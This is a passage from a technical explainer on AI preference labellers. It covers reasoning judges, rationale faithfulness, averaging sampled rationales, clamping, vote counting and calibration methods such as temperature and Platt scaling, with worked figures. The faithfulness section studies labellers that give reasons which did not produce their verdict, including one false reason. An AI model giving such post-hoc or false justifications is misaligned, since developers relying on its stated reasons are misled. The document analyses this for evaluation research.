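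The gains are largest on comparisons where the right answer can be checked. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges chose the better of two answers to programming tasks, with no ties allowed. The models trained to reason were consistently the best judges. Models without this training, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B also beat Prometheus-14B and the 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught judge, which both write ordinary rationales, so writing a rationale before the verdict was evidently not enough on these tasks. Training the reasoning models further as judges didn't always improve them.

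*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that switching the reasoning on raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.16 times the computation, because the model had to process a much longer prompt for every pair. On a multilingual test set, the average score was 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without.

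There is less evidence on subjective comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to compare responses that no program can check. The versions that reasoned matched the reference labels more often than those that didn't. But the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, itself a reasoning model, so the result shows that a small judge can imitate a larger one better when it reasons. It doesn't show whether the small judge also agrees better with people.

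The PRIMEAPE results allow a rough comparison with human choices. When the researchers requested no rationale, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which reason before they answer, scored 53.2 and 49.1 on truthfulness, while the older GPT-4o-mini scored 28.8. This large lead on the more factual criterion almost disappeared on overall quality, where the three models scored 49.1, 49.8 and 48.1. Reasoning can't explain all of that lead, because the models differ in many other ways and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 50.1 on truthfulness and 48.2 on overall quality.

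A model uses more compute the more it writes. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared matched judges with and without reasoning and found that both the gain in accuracy and the number of extra tokens varied widely between test sets. Larger judges had less to gain from picking the right mode for each pair, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. The paper recommends using reasoning selectively.

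One way to do this is to label every pair without reasoning, then send only the close ones to the reasoning mode. Suppose a label takes 1 unit of compute without reasoning and 10 with it, and 20% of the first-pass probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Labeling then takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per pair, compared with 10 for reasoning about every pair. This method misses pairs whose first label is confident but wrong, because they are never sent to the reasoning mode. Developers can estimate how often this happens by also running the reasoning mode on a random sample of the confident pairs.

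### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A rationale is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that led to the verdict. Developers depend on faithfulness when they read rationales to find out why a labeller prefers certain responses or to decide which labels to trust.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether rationales support the verdicts that follow them. Annotators read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the instruction or the responses, and said which response each rationale favoured. Where the judge had disagreed with the human label, annotators identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human choice from 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. So when the judges were wrong, their rationales usually still supported their verdicts.

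Checking whether a rationale supports its verdict is nearly useless for filtering out bad labels. Discarding every label that failed this check would have removed at most 13% of the wrong verdicts in that sample. The content of the rationales was a little more informative. By an automatic measure, rationales for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the points in the human reasons, while those for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. But a developer needs human reasons to calculate this coverage, and would then already have the human labels.

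A rationale that supports its verdict may still be unfaithful, because the labeller may have favoured one response from the start and then written whatever would justify it. Two earlier results give grounds to suspect this. In *LLM as a Scorer*, GPT-4 gave similar reasons whether its average score was 5.34 or 3.26, so the reasons alone did not determine the score. In the college example, the labeller gave a false reason for a choice that it also made without giving that reason.

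To test whether a rationale is faithful, the developer has to change it and see whether the verdict changes. The two-step procedure makes this easy because the developer can put any text in the second prompt. In the kitten pair, the developer could replace the claim that Summary 1 is accurate with a sentence saying that it names a parasite the post doesn't mention. If the probability of "1" hardly changes, the claim about accuracy had little effect on the verdict. The opening sentence, which declares Summary 1 better, needs a separate test because the labeller may be repeating it. Deleting that sentence and scoring the pair again would show how much of the preference depends on the reasons.

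Even a large shift would show only that the labeller uses the rationale when it gives its verdict. It could still have chosen the winner before writing the rationale. Comparing the probabilities of the two answer tokens before and after the rationale gives some indication of whether it did. If the rationales almost always favour the response that was already ahead, the labeller is probably justifying an existing preference. If they often reverse that preference, and the reversals agree with human choices more often than not, writing out the comparison is helping the labeller somewhat.

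## Getting a probability after a rationale

A developer who asks for a rationale usually still wants a preference probability at the end. The two-step procedure returns one, but it is usually close to 0 or 1, even when the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

### How a rationale sharpens the verdict

In the kitten pair, the labeller's rationale began with the statement that Summary 1 was better. With that sentence in the prompt, "1" is by far the most likely next token. Its probability depends mainly on how clearly the rationale favoured one summary, and hardly at all on how close the two summaries are in quality. Bai and colleagues had this problem in 2022. Their labeller typically wrote which option was better in its reasoning, and the probabilities that followed were very confident and poorly calibrated.

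Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening by the standard deviation of the labeller's probability distribution over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation averaged 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. For comparison, if the two verdicts count as 0 and 1, a preference probability of 0.70 has a standard deviation of √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.46. An average of 0.002 means that fewer than 1% of the preference probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9. Without a rationale, at most about 22% were in that range, so GPT-4o was already nearly certain on most pairs, and the rationale removed almost all the remaining uncertainty.

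### Averaging over the rationales

A reading taken after a rationale is conditional on that particular text. The labeller could have written many other rationales for the same pair, some of them favouring the other response. If z stands for a rationale, the preference probability the developer wants is

P(1 is better) = Σ P(z) × P(1 is better | z)

where the sum runs over every rationale the labeller might write. Nobody can list them all, but a developer can sample n of them and average the readings:

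p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Suppose the labeller writes ten rationales for the kitten pair. Seven cite the detail in Summary 1 as a strength and lead to a reading of 0.98. The other three mention that the post never names the parasite, and lead to a reading of 0.03. The average is (7 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.03)/10 = 0.695, or about 0.70, although no single reading is close to that value.

Most of the labeller's uncertainty in this example comes from differences between the ten rationales. The verdict's variance is 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212, of which 0.190 comes from these differences and only 0.022 from the uncertainty left after each rationale. A developer who reads the token probabilities after a single rationale therefore sees about a tenth of the uncertainty. For the same reason, token probabilities add little once there are several rationales. Counting seven verdicts out of ten gives 0.70, almost the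 same as 0.695, so a developer can use the count when a provider returns only text.

With ten rationales, the average probability has a sampling error of about 0.14, so it can't reliably distinguish a preference of 0.70 from one of 0.55 or 0.85. The table shows how the error shrinks with more rationales when the true average is 0.70 and each rationale leads to a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1.

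| Rationales | Sampling error | Chance that most favour the wrong response | Chance of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 30% | – |
| 4 | 0.23 | 8% | 26% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 4% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2% | 3% |
| 80 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A dozen rationales are usually enough to find which response the labeller prefers, but estimating the probability to within 0.05 takes about 80. Training data may not need this precision. With soft labels, one randomly sampled rationale per pair trains the reward model towards the same target as the full average, just as one random order does. This doesn't hold if the developer always uses the labeller's most likely rationale, because that rationale favours the same response every time.

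The average also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the labeller picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, all ten rationales would be identical and the average would be as extreme as a single reading. Raising the temperature varies the rationales more and usually softens the labels, but it may also make the rationales worse.

Even an exact average measures only how consistent the labeller is. If all ten rationales had overlooked the parasite, the average would have been 0.98, and more samples would not have revealed the mistake.

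### Clamping the probabilities

Bai and colleagues recognised that they would need several rationales per label to get soft labels this way. With 182,831 comparisons, ten rationales each would have meant more than 1.8 million. They clamped the probabilities instead, which costs nothing. For a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the rule is

p′ = min(0.6, max(0.4, p))

Clamping the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 slightly improved the results, and narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved them further, so the paper's main results use the narrower range. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses. These were qualitative judgments, and the paper gives no figures for the difference between the ranges.

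| Reading after the rationale | Clamped to 0.2–0.8 | Clamped to 0.4–0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Clamping never changes the winner, so agreement with human choices stays the same. It does weaken the preference; for example, clamping a reading of 0.98 to 0.60 reduces its log-odds from 3.89 to 0.41. It also erases every distinction outside the range, so an obvious winner and a moderately better response both get 0.60. After a rationale, few such distinctions remain because nearly all the readings are extreme. Clamping turns these readings into what are in effect hard labels with less confidence.

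A label that always gives the winner 0.60 is calibrated only if the labeller is right 60% of the time. The largest PaLM 2 matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, so its calibrated constant would be 0.78, and the narrower range would understate its reliability. The narrower range may therefore have worked better for Bai and colleagues mainly because it limited the gap between the reward model's scores, rather than because it improved calibration.

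A developer who combines clamping with averaging should clamp each reading first. In the kitten example, a seven-to-three split then gives (7 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.40)/10 = 0.54, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.58. Averaging first and then clamping gives 0.60 in both cases, which loses the information from the extra rationales.

### Why averaging lowered PaLM 2's agreement

Self-consistency means sampling several rationales and merging their answers. Lee and colleagues tried it on pairs of summaries with the largest PaLM 2, averaging the preference probabilities from 4 or 16 rationales for each order of the pair. With 16 rationales per order, each label took 32 queries instead of two.

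| Rationales in each order | Temperature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Agreement fell at every step, and the total drop of 5.2 points is too large and too regular to be chance. Lee and colleagues read the rationales and found no common pattern that explained the drop. They hypothesize that random sampling produces worse rationales than always choosing the most likely token.

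The results with four rationales support this, because they differed from those with 16 by at most 0.4 points. If the loss came from random disagreement among otherwise good rationales, quadrupling their number should have recovered some of it. The average was apparently already stable with four rationales, but it reflected the choices of a less accurate labeller.

The experiment changed the temperature and the number of rationales together. It has no result for a single rationale sampled at, say, 0.7, so it can't show whether averaging helped or hurt at a given temperature. Bai and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from five sampled rationales slightly improved accuracy on their 438 test comparisons. The two findings are compatible if averaging cancels some of the sampling noise but, for PaLM 2, not enough to make up for the lower quality of the rationales.

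The PaLM 2 results also don't show whether averaging improves calibration, because agreement depends only on which response gets the higher probability. Suppose one method always gives its chosen response a probability of 0.98 and is right on 78% of pairs. Another is right on only 73%, but it gives its choice 0.90 on half the pairs and 0.56 on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches those probabilities. The average squared error is 0.212 for the first method and 0.168 for the second, so the method with lower agreement gives better probabilities.

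Part of that advantage comes from less extreme probabilities. Replacing every 0.98 with 0.78 would lower the first method's error to 0.172, almost as low as the second's. A fair test of averaging should therefore compare it with single-rationale probabilities corrected in this way.

### Votes from reasoning judges

Newer work has returned to repeated sampling with models trained to reason. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) drew up to 20 samples per pair at a temperature of 0.5, half in each order. Each sample contained a chain of reasoning and a vote for A, B or a tie. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers counted votes instead of reading token probabilities because the verdict was almost fixed once the model had finished reasoning.

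The test pairs came from two collections of human-rated translations and six tasks in RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models. For the RewardBench 2 tasks, the researchers created ties by pairing two acceptable or two unacceptable responses, so about half or more of the pairs in each task were ties.

They compared a majority vote with a method that uses the whole count. If a votes favour A and b favour B, the method sets the odds of A against B to

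((a + 1)/(b + 1))^β

With β = 1, a split of seven to three gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67 excluding ties. A larger β gives more extreme odds for the same split. A separate term based on the number of tie votes sets the probability of a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted these settings on a random 5% of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often Gemini's final choice among A, B and a tie was correct.

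| Task | Majority, 4 samples | Majority, 12 samples | Fitted, 4 samples | Fitted, 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 62.9% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Precise instructions | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
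| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Ties | 84.4% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.8% |

Going from 4 samples to 12 raised the fitted method's accuracy by 0.6 to 4.0 points. On most tasks, accuracy levelled off at around 12 samples, with small further gains at 20 on three of them. The other two judges showed the same pattern. On mathematics, for example, the extra samples raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.7% for gpt-oss-120b and from 62.4% to 66.7% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

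The majority vote got slightly worse with more samples on all six RewardBench 2 tasks, probably because of how it handles ties. On factuality, 53.3% of the pairs were ties, but the majority vote produced a tie on only about 6%. If an even split counts as a tie, four votes tie by chance more often than twelve do, and on these tasks those ties are often correct.

Better handling of ties also explains much of the fitted method's lead. Calling every factuality pair a tie would have been right 53.3% of the time, more often than the majority vote and almost as often as the fitted method with four samples. When a labeller has to name a winner, the formula picks the same response as a majority vote for any positive β, and β changes only the strength of the preference. A developer whose pairs include few real ties should therefore see a much smaller gain in accuracy than the one in the table.

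Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared Gemini with eight human raters on the Chinese–English translations. They left out one rater at a time and treated the majority vote of the other seven as correct. Gemini matched that majority more often than the omitted rater did in four of the eight cases with two samples, and in seven with 12 samples.

These results show that repeated reasoning can improve a labeller's decisions, which the PaLM 2 experiment might have led developers to doubt. They are weaker evidence about preference probabilities, because the researchers scored only the final choice among three answers and not the probabilities that the fitted method produces. The levelling-off at 12 samples also applies to that choice. A vote share based on 12 samples still has a standard error of about 0.13 when the true share is 0.70.

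The votes also depend on the prompt. When Dadkhahi and colleagues had Gemini judge the same translation pairs with three similar prompts, the share of ties ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. Sampling more rationales from one prompt can't remove the effect of its wording, so a developer with a fixed number of queries may do better to spread them over several wordings.

### Avoiding repeated rationales

Leaving out the rationale avoids sharpening with the least compute. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's squared error was always lowest without a rationale. They didn't test averages over many rationales, so the comparison shows only that leaving out the rationale gave better probabilities than using one rationale in each order.

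Puech and colleagues sampled 16 single-letter answers per pair, which took much less compute than 16 chains of reasoning would have. To check the labels, two of the researchers judged 204 pairs themselves. The model agreed with one of them on 74.0% of the pairs and with the other on 73.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. These labels concern simulated students' tastes, so the result may not hold for pairs where the labeller has to work out which response is correct.

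On pairs like those, a developer may want the reasoning without generating it a dozen times. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the model's internal activations into an estimate of uncertainty. The researchers fitted the weights by minimising the estimates' squared error and left the judge unchanged. They report substantially better calibration than from asking the judge to state its confidence or generating several judgments, with about a tenth of the computation. Providers of closed models generally don't offer access to the activations the probe needs, so their customers have to rely on repeated samples or on correcting the confidence afterwards.

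## Calibrating the labeller's probabilities

A preference probability of 0.60 for Response X can mean that X has a 60% chance of matching a fixed human answer, such as an expert's choice or a majority vote, or that 60% of people would prefer X. A developer has to choose one of these targets before checking whether a labeller is well calibrated, because a labeller can be well calibrated for one but not the other.

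### The right answer or the share of people

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer X, the other 40% prefer Y, and the labeller estimates this split correctly. If the target is the majority's choice, the labeller should return 1.00 for X, because X is certain to be right. If the target is the share of annotators who prefer X, it should return 0.60. The table shows the squared error of each label under both targets.

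| Label for X | Error against the majority's choice | Average error against one random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The two targets are the same when the fixed answer comes from one annotator chosen at random, because that person prefers X with probability 0.60. They differ when it comes from a majority vote or an expert's ruling.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that the labeller's probability should match the share of annotators who prefer a response. Qualified annotators often disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, and a single verdict loses both this information and the minority's view. The argument is strongest on matters of taste, but if 40% of annotators miss the error in a wrong proof, a developer will usually want the label to favour the correct proof more strongly than 60 to 40.

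A label of 0.60 could mean that people would split 60 to 40, or that they would all agree but the labeller is uncertain which response they would choose. Asking more annotators would resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated the labeller is. The developer sorts the labelled pairs into bins by the probability the labeller gave the first response, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, the diagram plots the share of pairs in which people chose that response against the average probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the labeller is perfectly calibrated. If it is overconfident, they fall below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

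Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It usually works with the labeller's confidence, which is the probability of whichever response it favours and so lies between 0.5 and 1. For each bin, the developer takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

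Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 pairs. On 600 of them, its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 80% right. On the other 400, its confidence is 0.65 and it gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a labeller's confidence scores informative. A labeller that is right on 75% of pairs and gives every choice a confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for easy and hard pairs.

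The Brier score covers both aspects. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. If a labeller gives its choice 0.98 and is right 75% of the time, it scores

0.75 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.98)² = 0.240

With a label of 0.75 and the same choices, it would score

0.75 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75)² = 0.188

A labeller that always returns 0.50 scores 0.250, so overconfidence wipes out most of the benefit of being right three times in four. In general, a label p on pairs that go that way with frequency q has an expected score of

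(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.23² = 0.053, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when p equals q. A labeller can reduce this uncertainty by separating easy pairs from hard ones. If it is right on 95% of one half of the pairs and 55% of the other, and uses 0.95 and 0.55 as its probabilities, its score falls from 0.188 to 0.148.

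### Three sources of probability

A developer can read the probabilities of the answer tokens, count verdicts over repeated samples, or ask the model to state a probability as a number.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that the token probabilities of their 52-billion-parameter labeller were reasonably well calibrated on their 438 test comparisons. Training on these soft labels gave much better results than training on hard labels, and they suspected that good calibration was the reason. But that labeller was a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Later training by reinforcement learning doesn't push the probabilities towards those frequencies. If one answer earns more reward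 than another, the model does best by giving all the probability to the answer with more reward.

Post-trained models are now the usual labellers, and their token probabilities are much too extreme. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-70B on pairs from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 88%, and ECE from 0.092 to 0.239. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, the average confidence in each test equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 94% to 99%. *SCOPE* didn't test the pretrained versions, so its results don't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

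Li and colleagues compared all three sources on 1,000 pairs, using Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash cast ten votes on each pair, in the roles of different people. The share error is the average squared difference between the labeller's probability and the share of votes.

| Source of the probability | Gemma, share error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, share error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
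| Stated, no rationale | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated after a rationale | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Answer tokens | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |

Both models did best on both measures when they stated a probability after writing a rationale. Sampling used the most compute and did no better than reading the token probabilities once. Going from 10 samples to 30 lowered ECE by less than 0.01, because most of the error came from the labeller's consistent mistakes rather than from too few samples.

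The two measures in the table use different targets. Li and colleagues calculated ECE against the majority's choice and left out ties. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, a labeller that correctly returns 0.60 always matches the majority, so it looks underconfident by 0.40. The share error is the better guide for a developer who wants shares. Even a perfect labeller would not score zero, because ten votes are a small sample. The sampling variance alone is 0.025 on an evenly split pair.

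Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran a similar comparison on 490 pairs. In one version the prompt asked for the probability that A was better than B, and in the other Landesberg read the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The winner of each pair is the response with the higher reference score in the dataset, which may not be the one people would choose. The results form a reliability diagram in numbers:

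| Probability of A | Stated, average | A actually won | Tokens, average | A actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The mean error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight all five bins equally, while ECE weights them by size. Most token readings fell in the two end bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so the ECE for token probabilities would probably be higher than 0.27. With about 100 pairs in a bin, the observed share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the differences between the middle three rows for stated probabilities may be noise.

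Landesberg suggests that asking for a number makes the model consider its uncertainty, while asking for a letter only measures its commitment to an answer. That explanation is untested, and Landesberg doesn't name the judge model in the appendix that reports the comparison.

Stated confidence can also have a low ECE and still be useless. In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, it had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also measured AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. Stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, and token probabilities between 0.66 and 0.80. A model that gives roughly the same number every time would produce this mix of low ECE and AUROC near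 0.5.

The labeller's stated probabilities were better in Landesberg's study. When it gave a response more than a 0.8 probability of being better, that response won 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 46% to 59% for weaker preferences. The difference between the studies may come from the model or from the question, since Landesberg asked for the probability that A was better, while Badshah and colleagues asked for a confidence score separate from the verdict. A developer should therefore check both ECE and AUROC for the prompt in use.

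Access to the model also limits the choice. A developer can always read the token probabilities of an open-weight model they run, but providers of closed models decide whether to return them, and a provider may do so for some models and not others. If a model returns only text, the developer can ask it to state a probability or can sample its answer repeatedly. Puech and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each label and found that the labels' confidence predicted how often their two human raters chose the same response.

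### Corrections fitted to human labels

If the labeller's confidence is wrong in a regular way, a developer can correct it with a sample of human-labelled pairs and leave the model unchanged. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a number T:

corrected log-odds = ℓ/T

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the human-labelled pairs. An overconfident labeller needs a T above 1. At T = 3, the log-odds of a 0.98 probability fall from 3.89 to 1.30, which makes the probability 0.79. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.68, and 0.70 becomes 0.57. Temperature scaling never changes the winner, and it keeps these three probabilities distinct, whereas clamping gives them all the same value.

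Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved token probabilities for both their models. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.083 and its share error from 0.116 to 0.084. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.153 and its share error from 0.178 to 0.117. After scaling, token probabilities had a lower ECE and share error than stated probabilities for both models, so poor results before scaling aren't a good reason to reject token probabilities.

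The correction can also hide position bias. Dividing the log-odds by T shrinks the effect of order along with the effects of all other factors, and the average gap between Gemma's probabilities in the two orders fell from 0.191 to 0.124. But Gemma's choice still changed with the order on 20% of the pairs, the same as before.

Platt scaling adds a constant, so it can correct a lean as well as overconfidence:

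corrected log-odds = aℓ + c

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and c = 0. In Landesberg's token readings, a reading of 0.98 for A corresponded to a 61% chance of winning, and 0.03 to a 31% chance. The Platt curve through these two points has a slope of a = 0.17 and a constant of c = −0.21, so A has an even chance only when the labeller gives it 0.78. That would fit a labeller that favours "A", although 490 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

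Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reading should never receive a lower corrected probability. It starts from the observed frequencies and merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. In Landesberg's results for stated probabilities, A won 53% of the time in the third bin but 46% in the fourth. If the two bins are equally large, isotonic regression gives both the average, about 50%, and leaves the other three at 12%, 41% and 76%. In practice, the method usually starts from individual pairs instead of fixed bins. It can follow any rising curve, but it easily fits noise. If A happened to win all of the few pairs at the top of the range, isotonic regression would correct their probability to exactly 1.

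### Why the constant disappears after order swapping

A constant in the correction makes sense for readings from a single order, where it can cancel the labeller's lean towards one position or name. Once the developer has averaged both orders, X and Y are only names for the two responses, and exchanging them must not change the result. If the correction gives a response a probability of 0.65 when it is named X, it must also give that response 0.65 when it is named Y.

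Platt scaling breaks this rule unless c is zero. Suppose a = 1/3, c = 0.3 and the averaged log-odds for X are 0.9. The corrected log-odds are 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so X gets a probability of 0.65. Exchanging the names changes the averaged log-odds to −0.9 and the corrected log-odds to −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, so both responses get 0.50. The two results agree for every pair only if aℓ + c equals −(−aℓ + c), which requires c = 0. Cai and colleagues build the same symmetry into DIAL. Their model of a raw verdict includes a constant for order, but their models of the debiased preference and the human preference contain only the difference between two scores.

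For isotonic regression, the developer can enforce the symmetry by entering every labelled pair twice, once as p with its outcome and once as 1 − p with the opposite outcome.

A fitted constant clearly different from zero after swapping usually means that the names still carry information, for example because X always comes from the newer of two models. The constant then measures how much the labeller over- or underrates that model compared with people, and it has no meaning for pairs from other sources.

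Some methods estimate the lean without human labels. Contextual calibration replaces the content with a neutral string such as "N/A" and treats any remaining preference as bias. Batch calibration, like the α correction for position bias, uses the overall balance of choices. In tests by Li and colleagues, batch calibration barely changed ECE, which went from 0.129 to 0.126 for Gemma and from 0.210 to 0.213 for Qwen. Contextual calibration lowered Qwen's ECE to 0.189 but raised Gemma's to 0.160. These methods remove a lean, but the main fault in both models was overconfidence.

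### How many human labels, and for which task

A more flexible correction needs more human labels. Suppose a labeller has nearly the same extreme confidence on every pair and is right 75% of the time. Temperature scaling then means estimating that 75%, and 200 labels give a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If isotonic regression splits the same labels into five groups of 40, the margin in each group is about 13 points. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to fit a temperature, while isotonic regression needs perhaps a thousand or more.

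Statistical theory gives a similar rule. With enough data, fitting k numbers to n labels raises the expected cross-entropy loss by about k/(2n) above that of the best possible fit. Cai and colleagues use this result to decide how closely to tie human scores to those of the labellers. Ranking 20 chatbots from human choices alone means fitting 19 free scores, while assuming that human scores follow the labellers' common ranking leaves only one number to fit. The one-number model does better as long as its misfit adds less to the loss than estimating the other 18 numbers would. As human labels accumulate, the estimation error shrinks but the misfit doesn't, so the 19-score model eventually has the lower loss.

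What the corrected probabilities estimate also depends on the human labels. A correction fitted to individual annotators' choices estimates the share of people who prefer a response. This works even with one label per pair, because the outcomes average out over similar pairs. A correction fitted to majority votes estimates the chance that the majority prefers the response, which gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

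A correction fitted on one task may fail on another. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B had an implied average confidence of about 99% on both RewardBench and MT-Bench, but it was right on 85% of RewardBench pairs and 75% of MT-Bench pairs. A temperature fitted on RewardBench would therefore leave the model overconfident on MT-Bench by roughly ten points. The developer can't detect this from average confidence, which is about the same on both benchmarks, and so needs some human labels from each new task.

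Correcting an average is easier than correcting individual probabilities. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that marks single responses as correct or incorrect. Let p be the share it accepts, q₁ the rate at which it accepts correct responses, and q₀ the rate at which it rejects incorrect ones. The true share of correct responses is

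(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, for instance, an accepted share of 0.60 means half the responses are correct. For one setting with these rates, they estimate that about 200 human-labelled responses would give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1.

The formula still holds if the share of correct responses changes, provided that q₁ and q₀ stay the same. But the probability that an individual response is correct, given the judge's verdict, depends on that share. With the judge's two error rates unchanged, an accepted response is correct 75% of the time if half of all responses are correct, and 96% of the time if 90% are.

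### Training a judge to predict the split

A developer can also train the labeller to state better probabilities. Li and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using two training methods with about 50,000 votes each. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the model to write the share of votes for Response B. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The model stated a probability p that B was better and received the reward

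1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. Output without a readable number earned nothing.

Single votes are enough to train calibrated probabilities because the reward is one minus the squared error, which is the quantity averaged in the Brier score. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer B. Stating a 0.60 probability for B gives an average reward of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for stating 0.50 and 0.60 for stating 1.00. Stating the true share gives the highest average reward, even though the model is never given that share. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, but it gave worse results, perhaps because the large penalties made training less stable.

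The table compares the trained models with their original token probabilities. Agreement means matching the majority of the ten votes. The fine-tuned models gave no rationale.

| Method | Gemma, agreement | Gemma, share error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, share error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 | 73.8% | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 | 74.0% | 0.117 | 0.153 |
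| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 | 82.6% | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 | 85.8% | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave Gemma a lower ECE than any form of training did, although Li and colleagues state that their methods beat the alternatives on all measures. Scaling also achieved most of the reduction in Gemma's share error. Training had a clearer advantage on the weaker Qwen model and in agreement, which temperature scaling can't improve.

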